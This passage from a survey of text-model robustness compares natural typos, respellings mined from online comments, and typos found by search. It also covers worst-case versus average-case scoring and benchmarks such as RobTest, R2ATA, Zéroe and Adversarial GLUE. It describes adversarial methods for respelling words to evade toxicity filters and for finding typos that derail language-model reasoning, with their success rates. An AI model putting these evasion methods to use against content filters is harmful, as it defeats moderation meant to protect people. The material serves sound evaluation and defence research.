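| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Natural errors lowered the systems' BLEU scores by 56% to 69%. Synthetic errors lowered them further, but this doesn't mean that real errors are milder, because the synthetic versions changed most or all of the words and the natural ones changed about half or fewer. Even 40% is far more than an ordinary writer misspells. The results show that the systems of 2017 failed on heavily misspelled text that people could often read, but not how well they handled occasional typos, and those systems are long out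 of date.

Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the German natural errors by hand. They attributed 34% to the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for *Trotzdem*, and 32% to missing letters. Their synthetic errors did not directly imitate either kind, which they suggest is one reason training on synthetic errors did little to help the systems handle natural ones. The sample is small and the sources include learners' writing, so the mix of errors probably differs from that of fluent writers. It certainly differs from that of the young adults copying phrases, whose errors mostly came from hitting the wrong key.

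Researchers disagree about whether errors collected this way are natural. *NoiseQA* (2021) classifies them as synthetic because a program has moved them out of the sentences in which people made them. Sperduti and Moreo call them hybrid. To build a test set of errors made in context, *NoiseQA* had three people retype English questions, and 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the original by at least one character.

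Typos also have to be separated from other edits. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched 320,000 Wikipedia pages in six languages and kept pairs of words a single character edit apart, which gave them 9,370 English typos and 15,000 German ones. But a one-edit rule excludes every swap of neighbouring letters, such as "teh", and other common misspellings that are two edits from the correct word, such as "tommorow". It also accepts some correctly spelled words, as in a German example from the paper that replaces *hören* ("hear") with *hörten* ("heard").

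The *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019), which contains more than 350,000 corrections from software projects, instead uses a small classifier trained to tell typo corrections from changes of meaning. Both collections, however, include only errors that somebody noticed and thought worth correcting.

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) uses collections of corrected writing to estimate how often people make each type of error, then generates new errors at those rates. This method can misspell words that have no recorded error, and it keeps the proportions of error types roughly right as long as the people whose errors it imitates write like those in the collections.

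### Spellings mined from online comments

People who respell a word to get past a filter have no reason to correct it, so edit histories contain few examples. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for these respellings in 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Reddit comments, search queries and 12.7 million comments from news sites. They chose sources likely to contain offensive language. Their method, ANTHRO, groups words by sound and then filters them by edit distance.

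The sound code is based on Soundex, an old system for matching surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues changed it to treat a lookalike character such as "0" as the letter it resembles, and added a stricter setting that keeps the first two letters. Under that setting, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

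The program gives every distinct word in the collection a code and stores words with the same code together. To find respellings of "dirty", it looks up its code, DI630, and discards any word more than a chosen number of edits away. The collection yielded over 600,000 spellings, counting different capitalisations separately, so there are fewer distinct misspellings.

Checking sound as well as edit distance prevents some mismatches. "Now" and "not" are one edit apart, but the *t* gives "not" a different sound code, so the program wouldn't offer one as a respelling of the other. Some mismatches remain, such as "amazin" for "amazon", since "amazin" is probably "amazing" without its last letter.

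The filter also rejects ordinary typos. For their attack, Le and colleagues used the stricter sound code and allowed only one edit. This excludes swaps of neighbouring letters, such as "durg" for "drug" or "saef" for "safe", because a swap takes two edits.

The attack works much like TextBugger. It finds the words that most influence the classifier and tries the mined spellings of each. On three datasets of abusive comments, it fooled BERT on 71% to 82% of the texts and RoBERTa, a related model that distinguishes capital letters, on 78% to 93%. TextBugger fooled BERT on 76% to 94% and RoBERTa on 72% to 87%. Although limited to spellings that people had used, the attack was only slightly less effective than TextBugger against BERT, and it was more effective against RoBERTa.

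### Checking whether the spellings are real

Le and colleagues checked realism by having each attack generate every spelling it could for a list of offensive words, then counting how many of those spellings people had used. For news sites, they took more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments. For Reddit, they took five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had written it.

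| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

ANTHRO does better on this check partly because its spellings came from things people had written, including about two million Reddit comments and the 12.7 million news comments, while TextBugger makes its spellings by rule. For the news check, Le and colleagues probably used a set of 34 million comments that does not overlap with the ones they mined. If so, the check did not simply match ANTHRO's spellings to the comments they came from. But ANTHRO still had an advantage, because people on similar sites tend to respell the same words in similar ways. The Reddit check may include some of the mined comments.

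ANTHRO's spellings all came from human writing, but 44% of them did not appear in the 34 million news comments, so people have probably written some of the TextBugger spellings that were missing. The percentages also favour an attack that generates fewer spellings. ANTHRO scored 55.7% and TextBugger 7.1%, but their numbers of matches in the news comments were much closer, at 16,000 and 11,000.

Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as an attack that inserts lookalike characters, while Gao and colleagues describe it as using random letters. Its near-zero scores probably apply only to the lookalike version.

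The check is good evidence that VIPER's accented spellings and many of TextBugger's spellings are rare in comments. It is weaker evidence that ANTHRO is realistic, since it only shows whether a spelling exists, not how often people use it. A better test would collect misspellings from a kind of writing that none of these methods had drawn on, then measure how many of them each method could generate and whether it generated the common ones most often.

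Le and colleagues also asked people to compare the two strongest attacks. Participants saw a toxic comment together with ANTHRO's and TextBugger's versions of it, and chose the one that better kept the meaning. In a separate task, they chose the one more likely to have been written by a person. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that everyone preferred ANTHRO, the averages were:

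| Judges | Kept the meaning | More likely written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each average is based on about 50 observations. Participants found "faiilure" easier to understand than "faioure", and preferred "gaarbage" to "garage", which is a different word. These ratings depend less directly on the mined comments than the first check does, but they are not entirely independent of them, because some participants searched Reddit to see whether people used a spelling. The ratings show that ANTHRO's texts looked more human than TextBugger's, but not whether readers would take them for ordinary comments, which is the question Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about word changes.

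### Slips and deliberate respellings

Mined respellings and typing slips are both realistic, but they come from different kinds of writers. A hurried typist wants the system to understand the word, while someone evading a filter does not. Some of the respellings mined by ANTHRO, such as "Hi-Larious", look more like jokes than typing slips or attempts to evade a filter. Sperduti and Moreo add that sociolinguists avoid calling such spellings errors, since people also use them to represent a dialect or show that they belong to a group.

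Accidental typos can occur in any word, including words that have no effect on a classifier's decision, whereas people evading a filter respell the words they expect it to look for. Le and colleagues found that these people repeat letters, add hyphens, change capitalization and substitute letters that sound alike, without following fixed rules.

Spelling alone doesn't always show whether a misspelling is deliberate, since "tomoro" could be shorthand or a sincere attempt at "tomorrow". *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that imitate innocent typos so that readers will think the text is badly written rather than tampered with.

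A test based on typing errors therefore suits a search engine or a translator, while one based on mined respellings suits a content filter. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set for filters from respellings that social media users had written, and found that these could still mislead BERT and Perspective. Any fixed collection of respellings will go out of date, because a writer whose "dirrrty" is now blocked can add another *r*. Typing errors change more slowly, mainly when people change keyboards or their phones start correcting different words.

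## Average errors and worst-case errors

Suppose two people post "The btuler did it" on the film forum. One typed "btuler" by accident. The other tried thirty spellings of "butler" and kept the one the filter let through. The filter receives the same text from both, but the two cases call for different tests. To learn how often accidental typos make the filter fail, a researcher should test it on randomly drawn typos and count the errors. To learn whether a persistent person can get past it, the researcher should look for any typo that works, however rare.

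### Two scores from the same altered texts

Suppose a researcher makes $m$ altered versions of each of $N$ texts. Let $x_{ij}$ be version $j$ of text $i$, and $y_i$ the correct label. Average-case accuracy is the share of all the versions that the model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which the model gets every version right:

$$A_{avg} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) = y_i], \qquad A_{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{j}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) = y_i]$$

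The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Attack success rate is also a worst-case measure, because an attack counts as successful if even one version works.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can be very far apart. If a model fails on each altered version of a text independently 5% of the time, its average-case accuracy is 95% however many versions the researcher tries. Its worst-case accuracy is the probability that it fails on none of them, which is 95% with one version, 60% with ten, and $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, with a hundred. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the number of tries.

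Real failures need not be independent, and how they are spread matters a good deal. Here are two imaginary models, each tested on ten versions of ten sentences:

| Model | Errors | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten versions of one sentence | 90% | 90% |
| B | One version of each sentence | 90% | 0% |

Random typos would lead to equally many errors from either model. An attacker could use typos to make model B err on any of the ten sentences, but typos would not change model A's outputs.

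*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes this spread with a curve that shows, for each $\tau$, the proportion of questions a model answers correctly in at least a share $\tau$ of their wordings. The area under the curve equals the average accuracy. Model A's curve is flat at 90%, while model B's stays at 100% until $\tau = 0.9$ and then drops to zero, so the areas are equal. The paper proves that when two such curves have equal areas and cross once, the model with the flatter curve answers at least as many questions correctly in every wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds best-case accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, and calls the difference between best-case and worst-case accuracy the reliability gap.

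Software engineers have long distinguished testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. Zhao (2026) draws this distinction in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, noting that a test on representative input may find fewer unknown faults but give better evidence about ordinary use. Zhao also treats security as a separate claim that needs its own argument. By this reasoning, a low average error on random typos is no evidence that a filter will withstand someone trying to beat it, and one successful attack is poor evidence that ordinary users have a problem.

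### Eight kinds of change

RobTest, a toolkit that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) present in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, reports both average and worst-case scores. They built it for people who want to compare models rather than attacks. Several of them had also written the 2022 paper that questioned the need for stealth, and RobTest is meant for evaluation, one of the four purposes that paper distinguished. The toolkit uses changes that real users or attackers plausibly make, whether or not the changes are hard to notice. The examples below alter the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

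| Kind of change | Example | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "swet adn playful" | Benign or malicious |
| Lookalike characters | "ŝmârt" | Benign or malicious |
| Sound-alike spelling | "wotch", "romentic" | Benign or malicious |
| Synonym | "naughty" for "playful" | Benign |
| Word that fits the context | "teleplay" for "comedy" | Benign |
| Inflection | "watched", "comedies" | Benign |
| Sentence structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." | Benign |
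| Distraction | "True is not False." added at the end | Malicious |

The three spelling changes have both labels because ordinary users and attackers can each produce them, and RobTest generates a version for each. In the benign version, it makes one edit in each word it changes and measures the size of the change by word modification rate. In the malicious version, it may damage a word more heavily and uses relative edit distance instead.

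RobTest can alter words chosen at random, or it can alter the most influential words, which it identifies from either the model's confidence scores or its gradients. Chen and colleagues saw no advantage in using gradients in pilot experiments, so they report results only for random selection and confidence scores.

### What happened to RoBERTa

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, with at least 100 altered versions of each text at each size of change. These are the accuracies of the smaller model, RoBERTa-base, on film-review sentences with malicious typos:

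| Characters changed | Random words, average | Random words, worst case | Influential words, average | Influential words, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 0.2% | 51.5% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 48.9% | 7.3% |
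| 60% | 54.4% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 5.8% |

With 5% of the characters changed, which is five edits in a 100-character sentence, the model was right 90.1% of the time on average but right on every version of only 35.5% of the sentences. If the model had the same 9.9% chance of failing on every version of every sentence, it would be right on all 100 versions of a sentence with probability $0.901^{100}$, or about 0.003%. The failures must therefore cluster on certain sentences.

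Some of the clustering is unsurprising, because the model got 4.7% of the sentences wrong before anyone altered them. If it kept getting them wrong, they account for nearly half of the 9.9% average error. The other errors fall on the roughly 600 sentences that the model originally got right and then got wrong at least once. Under the same assumption, the model failed on about 9 in 100 versions of a typical sentence in this group. An ordinary writer would seldom run into such an error, but someone who tried a few dozen typos probably would.

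The 355 survivors are not necessarily safe either. A sentence that fails on 3% of all possible versions has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 random ones. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* gives the same caveat for its label "reliable", which means only that the model succeeded on every wording tried.

Targeting influential words lowered average accuracy at 5% from 90.1% to 71.7%, but it raised worst-case accuracy from 35.5% to 66.3%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the targeted attack alters only certain words and so explores fewer possibilities. If its 100 versions all damage the same few words, they tend to succeed or fail together, whereas random placement sometimes finds a harmful edit that the targeted attack missed. A measured worst case therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and it can only overstate how robust the model is. This makes 35.5% the better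 estimate of the two, and the true figure is probably lower.

Another drawback of worst-case accuracy is that it soon reaches zero. With 20% of the characters changed at random, RoBERTa-base and the larger RoBERTa-large both scored 2.1%, but their average accuracies still differed, at 73.5% and 77.7%. Chen and colleagues added the average partly for this reason.

Benign typos did much less damage. With one edit in each of 5% of the words, or one typo in a 20-word sentence, average accuracy was 94.2% and worst-case accuracy was 64.2%. Even the average understates the accuracy most users would experience, because the test puts typos in every sentence. If 80% of sentences had no typos, 15% had them in 5% of their words and 5% had them in 10%, RoBERTa-base would be right about 95.0% of the time, compared with 95.3% on clean text.

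### A size limit for a different reason

Chen and colleagues defend visible changes with a film review that contains "chancs" and "takke". A filter based on similarity or perplexity might discard this sentence as unnatural, but Chen and colleagues want it in the test because real users write this way and the meaning is intact. The TextBugger attack's version of the same review contains "grwat lezps of fith" and "pay5 off", and they call it invalid. Both versions contain plain misspellings and differ mainly in how many.

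To see how validity changes with size, they took 50 altered texts that had fooled the model for each kind and size of change. Three annotators saw each text beside the original and its label, and voted on whether the label and the relevant meaning had survived. A text that was hard to understand counted as invalid. The table gives the share of valid texts for most of the kinds:

| Kind of change | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
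|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, malicious | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Typos, benign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Lookalike characters, malicious | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Sound-alike spelling, malicious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Synonym | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Word that fits the context | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Inflection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
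| Sentence structure | not rated | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a perturbation size of 5%, nearly all the malicious typos that fooled the model were valid, so the fall in worst-case accuracy to 35.5% reflects a real weakness. At 30%, three quarters of those that fooled it were invalid, so the worst-case accuracy of 0.4% mostly reflects errors on text that people can't classify either.

Synonyms are a harder case than typos for anyone who prefers changes that don't look like tampering. With 5% of the words replaced, worst-case accuracy was 41.2%, close to the figure for typos, but fewer than half of the successful replacements were valid. That share probably makes synonyms look worse than they are, because the annotators judged only texts that had fooled the model. A replacement that reverses a review's sentiment ought to change the model's answer, so invalid texts are more likely to end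 up in the sample. However, typos went through the same selection, and 96% were still valid at this size.

Chen and colleagues drop the rule that a change must be hard to notice, but they bring back a size limit to protect validity. They compared the size of the change with grammar errors, sentence similarity and perplexity as predictors of which texts the annotators would accept. When they sorted the texts into five levels by each measure, validity rose steadily with the level only for size.

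Size predicts validity much better within one kind of change than across kinds. At a 50% change, 6% of the malicious typos remained valid, compared with all of the sound-alike spellings. The unit matters even for typos, since one edit in each of half the words left 82% valid. Units also differ between kinds of change, and a single cap would be too loose for synonyms or too strict for respellings.

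RobTest applies the limit gradually. It combines the scores for different sizes into one number and gives the small changes more weight. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ be the scores from the heaviest change to the lightest. Starting with $V_1 = \theta_1$, the program calculates

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

with $\beta = 0.5$, so each step averages the running total with the next score. For the worst-case scores on random words, the scores from 60% down to 5% are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1, 13.5 and 35.5. The running total goes from 0.1 to 0.1, 0.15, 0.275, 1.19, 7.34 and finally 21.4, which is the model's reported score. (On the average-case scores the same formula gives 83.1, where the paper prints 82.7.)

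Half of the weight falls on the 5% level, a quarter on the 10% level and an eighth on the 20% level. The 5% level contributes 17.75 of the 21.4 points. This weighting suits typos, whose validity drops sharply somewhere between 10% and 30%, but it gives little weight to heavy sound-alike spellings, which the annotators almost always accepted.

Changing $\beta$ greatly affects the result, which would be 9.6 at 0.8 and 30.6 at 0.2. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but their formula does the opposite. For future work, they suggest a better scheme that uses the annotators' ratings as the weights.

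### Typos chosen by search

RoBERTa is a classifier with a few possible answers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, looked for harmful typos in questions that chatbots had to reason through, much as Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton had looked for harmful one-character changes to classifier inputs in 2019. Their attack works in rounds:

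- It uses the model's gradients to find the words in the question that most influence the output.
- It makes a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of those words. The typo may be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
- It keeps the candidate that makes the model most likely to reply that it is unable to answer, and begins the next round from there.

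Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 43.7% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. One searched typo lowered this to 38.6%, four to 27.1% and eight to 19.2%. The more telling comparison is between four searched typos and typos that a program placed at random, averaged over the mathematics problems, a set of hard reasoning tasks and a set of exam questions:

| Model | No typos | Random typos | Searched typos |
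|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered these models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points, while typos found by search lowered them by 8.3 to 11.9. Gan and colleagues found the typos for Vicuna-33B by attacking Mistral-7B, so an attacker did not need access to the larger model to do more damage than random typos. The search follows only one path and aims for a refusal rather than a wrong answer, so more harmful typos may well exist.

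Gan and colleagues collected the altered questions into a benchmark called R2ATA. Eight typos lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 88% to 81% for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, and from 72% to 58% for the older ChatGPT model. These results come from samples of 100 questions, and all of the models are now long out of date.

R2ATA also shows how loosely researchers use the word "imperceptible". Gan and colleagues apply it to their typos, although one altered question about the price of beef jerky contains "eacn" and "jer kg". They did not show the questions to readers, and relied instead on the heavy token-level overlap between the original and altered prompts and on GPT-4's good performance. Neither is evidence about whether a person would notice "eacn", and GPT-4's performance suggests only that the question was still understandable. R2ATA is better described as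 a worst-case test with visible changes.

### Right every time

Average accuracy losses from typos are small in more recent models. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text, and the heaviest keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. One model, Gemma-3-27B-it, lost less accuracy with heavy typos than with light ones. These figures are averages, like the 90.1% for RoBERTa-base, so a harmful typo could still exist for many of the questions.

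The best recent evidence on the gap between being usually right and always right comes from a test without typos. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four, whose versions differ in wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total.

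The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, scored 97.8% on the first measure and 92.4% on the second. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right for only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families, so its errors cluster, as RoBERTa's did.

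These figures don't measure the effect of typos, because none of the variations is a misspelling, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. They also chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed on one of four attempts, so errors are probably more common than on easy questions in general.

The repeated attempts do point to a problem for worst-case typo tests of chatbots. RoBERTa gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text, but a chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. If a chatbot fails independently on 2.2% of attempts at an unaltered question, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 89%. A researcher who tried 100 typos would find a "harmful" one for most questions even if typos had no effect. To separate the effects of typos from these random failures, the researcher also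 has to ask the unaltered question 100 times and retest any typo that seems to cause a failure.

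## How benchmarks have handled the choice

Most robustness benchmarks have included visible typos. They differ far more in how heavily a text may be altered, whether people check the result, and whether the typos are random or chosen to hurt a model's performance.

### Attack libraries

TextAttack and OpenAttack are open-source collections of published attacks that anyone can run on their own model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides every attack into four parts: a goal, such as changing a classifier's answer; the changes the attack may try; the constraints an altered text must satisfy; and a method of searching for a change that works.

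The library runs 16 attacks on the same model and data, but each attack keeps its own constraints. Three attacks that make typos limit their changes in different ways. DeepWordBug caps the edit distance, the attack by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton caps the number of changed words and leaves short words alone, and TextBugger requires the whole altered text to have a high cosine similarity to the original. PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms, has no limit except a rule shared by all 16 attacks, which forbids replacing very common words such as "the".

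Morris and colleagues ran several of these attacks on one small classifier trained on 3,000 film-review sentences. It correctly classified 77.3% of the unaltered sentences, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 59.0% under the Pruthi attack. Both attacks make typos, but they search differently and limit edits differently. The limits probably explain much of the gap, so neither figure measures the classifier's accuracy on typos in general.

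TextAttack's scores are worst-case measures. In an example from its guide, a classifier correctly labelled 157 of 200 reviews, and DeepWordBug then fooled it on 128 of those 157, an attack success rate of 81.5%. The classifier was still right on 29 of the 200 reviews, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, ran 15 attacks on BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences that it had classified correctly. They considered the attacks too diverse for common constraints, so they kept the default settings and only capped queries at 500 per sentence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran some of the same attacks on sentences from the same film-review collection and reported results averaged over three targets: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

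| Attack | Change | Success rate, Zeng and colleagues | Success rate, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 90% | 95% |
| SememePSO | Synonyms | 82% | 89% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that fit the context | 87% | 40% |
| TextBugger | Mainly typos | 25% | 88% |

BERT-Attack looks far more dangerous than TextBugger in the first test but less dangerous in the second. The targets differed, but TextFooler's rate hardly changed, so the attacks' settings probably account for much of the reversal. TextBugger's settings clearly differed, since Wang and colleagues used only its typos, while the version in OpenAttack can also replace whole words.

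OpenAttack also scores the quality of the altered texts, treating fewer grammar errors and lower perplexity as better. The proofreading program LanguageTool found an average of 6.1 errors in DeepWordBug's texts and 15.8 in VIPER's, compared with 2.9 in PWWS's. As in the drug example, the score penalises typos that readers can understand.

### Zéroe and the case for spelling changes only

*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) introduces a benchmark called Zéroe that contains only changes to spelling and spacing. Eger and Benz argue that synonym attacks are implausible in spam and on social media. To find a synonym that fools a filter, a person would need to know the filter's training data or inner workings, or have unlimited access to its outputs. Someone without that knowledge or access would more likely mistype a word, spell it by sound or put symbols between its letters.

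The argument applies to searching for a successful attack, whether with typos or synonyms. Finding the one typo that fools a filter also requires access to the filter's answers, and people can replace a word with a euphemism without a dictionary. Zéroe avoids this search by altering randomly chosen words, so it is an average-case test that needs no access to the model.

The rule for including a change in Eger and Benz's benchmark is that people should still be able to read the result. They rely on earlier reading research for this, including the study of jumbled letters by Rayner and colleagues, and did not test readers themselves. The one exception is words with all their letters scrambled, which they include "for completeness" while doubting that people read them well.

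The benchmark has ten kinds of change, though its abstract counts nine. Each comes at three levels, which alter up to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on three tasks:

- Tagging means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text was 97%, and guessing would give about 16%.
- Inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 90%, and guessing would give about 33%.
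- Toxicity detection is scored by the chance that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. RoBERTa scored 0.93, and guessing would give 0.50.

The table gives the scores at the low, middle and high levels.

| Change | "attacks" becomes | Tagging, % | Inference, % | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner letters scrambled | aacttks | 86 / 71 / 68 | 68 / 53 / 52 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
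| All letters scrambled | tstkaac | 82 / 58 / 40 | 70 / 46 / 38 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Symbols inserted | at:ta:ck:s | 81 / 47 / 18 | 76 / 52 / 35 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 85 / 62 / 45 | 72 / 52 / 41 | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Last letter removed | attack | 89 / 77 / 75 | 80 / 73 / 72 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Words joined | attacksare | not tested | 86 / 78 / 69 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
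| Neighbouring keys | attaxks | 85 / 62 / 41 | 77 / 60 / 44 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Recorded human errors | attacs | 85 / 65 / 50 | 78 / 66 / 56 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Sound-alike spelling | attaks | 91 / 89 / 89 | 87 / 85 / 83 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Lookalike characters | häruplēs (for "harmless") | 81 / 48 / 22 | 53 / 35 / 34 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.48 |

The low level is the most informative because it is the most likely to leave the text readable. Even at that level, real human errors lowered inference accuracy from 90% to 78%. At the high level, some of the losses probably come from text that people could not read either.

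The rows are not directly comparable because Zéroe doesn't limit the size of a change. Removing the last letter changes one character per altered word, while inserting symbols may add one between almost every pair of letters. Eger and Benz plotted the loss against the edit distance and found a roughly straight line, so a change's rank depends heavily on how many characters it alters.

Two of the results also have causes other than spelling. Inserted symbols and lookalike characters break words into many tokens, and Eger and Benz suspect that this made some texts too long for RoBERTa, so their endings were cut off. The sound-alike spellings look harmless partly because the program that generated them often returned the original word or discarded its own replacement.

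Eger and Benz then trained RoBERTa on a mixture of all the kinds of change except the one they were testing, to imitate a defender who does not know which kind an attacker will use. They measured scores as a percentage of the score on unaltered text. Averaged over the kinds of change, this training raised the score by 4 points for tagging, 10 for inference and 9 for toxicity. Training on the same kind of change as the test raised it by 16, 20 and 12 points. The gains varied widely between kinds of change. For inference, training raised accuracy on low-level lookalikes from 53% to 71%, but for tagging, accuracy on heavily inserted symbols rose only from 18% to 19%.

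Some of the gains may be overstated because the kinds of error overlap. A model tested on words with scrambled inner letters had still been trained on fully scrambled words, and one tested on recorded human errors had been trained on keyboard slips.

### What people removed from Adversarial GLUE

Adversarial GLUE has the strictest entry rules of these suites. Wang and colleagues took five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests, and applied 14 attacks. Five of these change words, including TextBugger for typos and an attack that mixes typos with other replacements. Another five change or add sentences, and the other four are collections of examples that people wrote or built from templates. A text from an automatic word attack had to meet four conditions:

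1. It fooled all three of the target models, not just the one the attack had used.
2. No more than 15% of its words had changed.
3. At least four of five annotators gave it the same label.
4. That label was the original one.

The paper's detailed figures do not support its abstract's statement that around 90% of the attacks' texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators. About 90% of the texts did fail at least one condition, but the first two conditions removed most of these before any person saw them. On film reviews, the first two conditions removed 87% of TextBugger's texts, and the annotators removed less than 3%.

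The share of texts that annotators rejected, out of those that reached them, is a better guide to validity. It can be calculated from the paper's figures:

| Task | TextBugger (typos) | The four other word attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 22% | 50% to 65% |
| Inference, mixed sources (MNLI) | 35% | 77% to 83% |
| Inference, news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 26% | 57% to 68% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 54% | 71% to 76% |
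| Whether two questions are duplicates | 45% | 71% to 83% |

Typos had the lowest rejection rate on all five tasks, though annotators still rejected more than half of them on the question-answering task. The same pool of annotators judged typos and synonyms under the same rules, so this comes close to the direct comparison that the separate studies of readers could not provide. The results cover only texts that had already fooled three models and stayed under the 15% cap, so they don't show how valid typos or synonyms are in general.

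On three of the five tasks, the size limit removed a larger share of texts from TextBugger, which introduces typos, than from any other word attack. On RTE it removed 42% of TextBugger's texts, against 8% to 23% for the others, although the annotators later rejected typos least often.

Typos still made up 933 of the 4,978 texts in the finished test, more than any other kind of word change. Wang and colleagues kept the misspellings because annotators agreed on the labels, which the researchers took as evidence that the typos did not much affect understanding. Under this rule, a text needs a valid label, but readers may notice the change.

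The best model in the paper, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9% on the new test, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks. BERT fell from 85.8% to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues chose texts from automatic attacks that had fooled earlier models, so these scores don't measure how often a typo causes an error. The errors do carry over to other models. ELECTRA, which was not a target, scored 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%.

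### Typos that should leave the answer alone

CheckList, introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), borrows from software testing, where engineers check behaviours one by one. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should affect it in a known way. The typo test is an invariance test that swaps two neighbouring letters, as in "no thakns".

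Each text gets one random swap, and the test measures how often the model's prediction changes. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues count a change as a failure only if the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1.

| Task | System | Failures after one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets to airlines | Microsoft | 5.6% |
| | Google | 10.2% |
| | Amazon | 10.4% |
| | BERT | 5.2% |
| | RoBERTa | 3.8% |
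| Duplicate questions | BERT | 18.2% |
| | RoBERTa | 12.0% |
| Questions about a passage | BERT | 11.6% |

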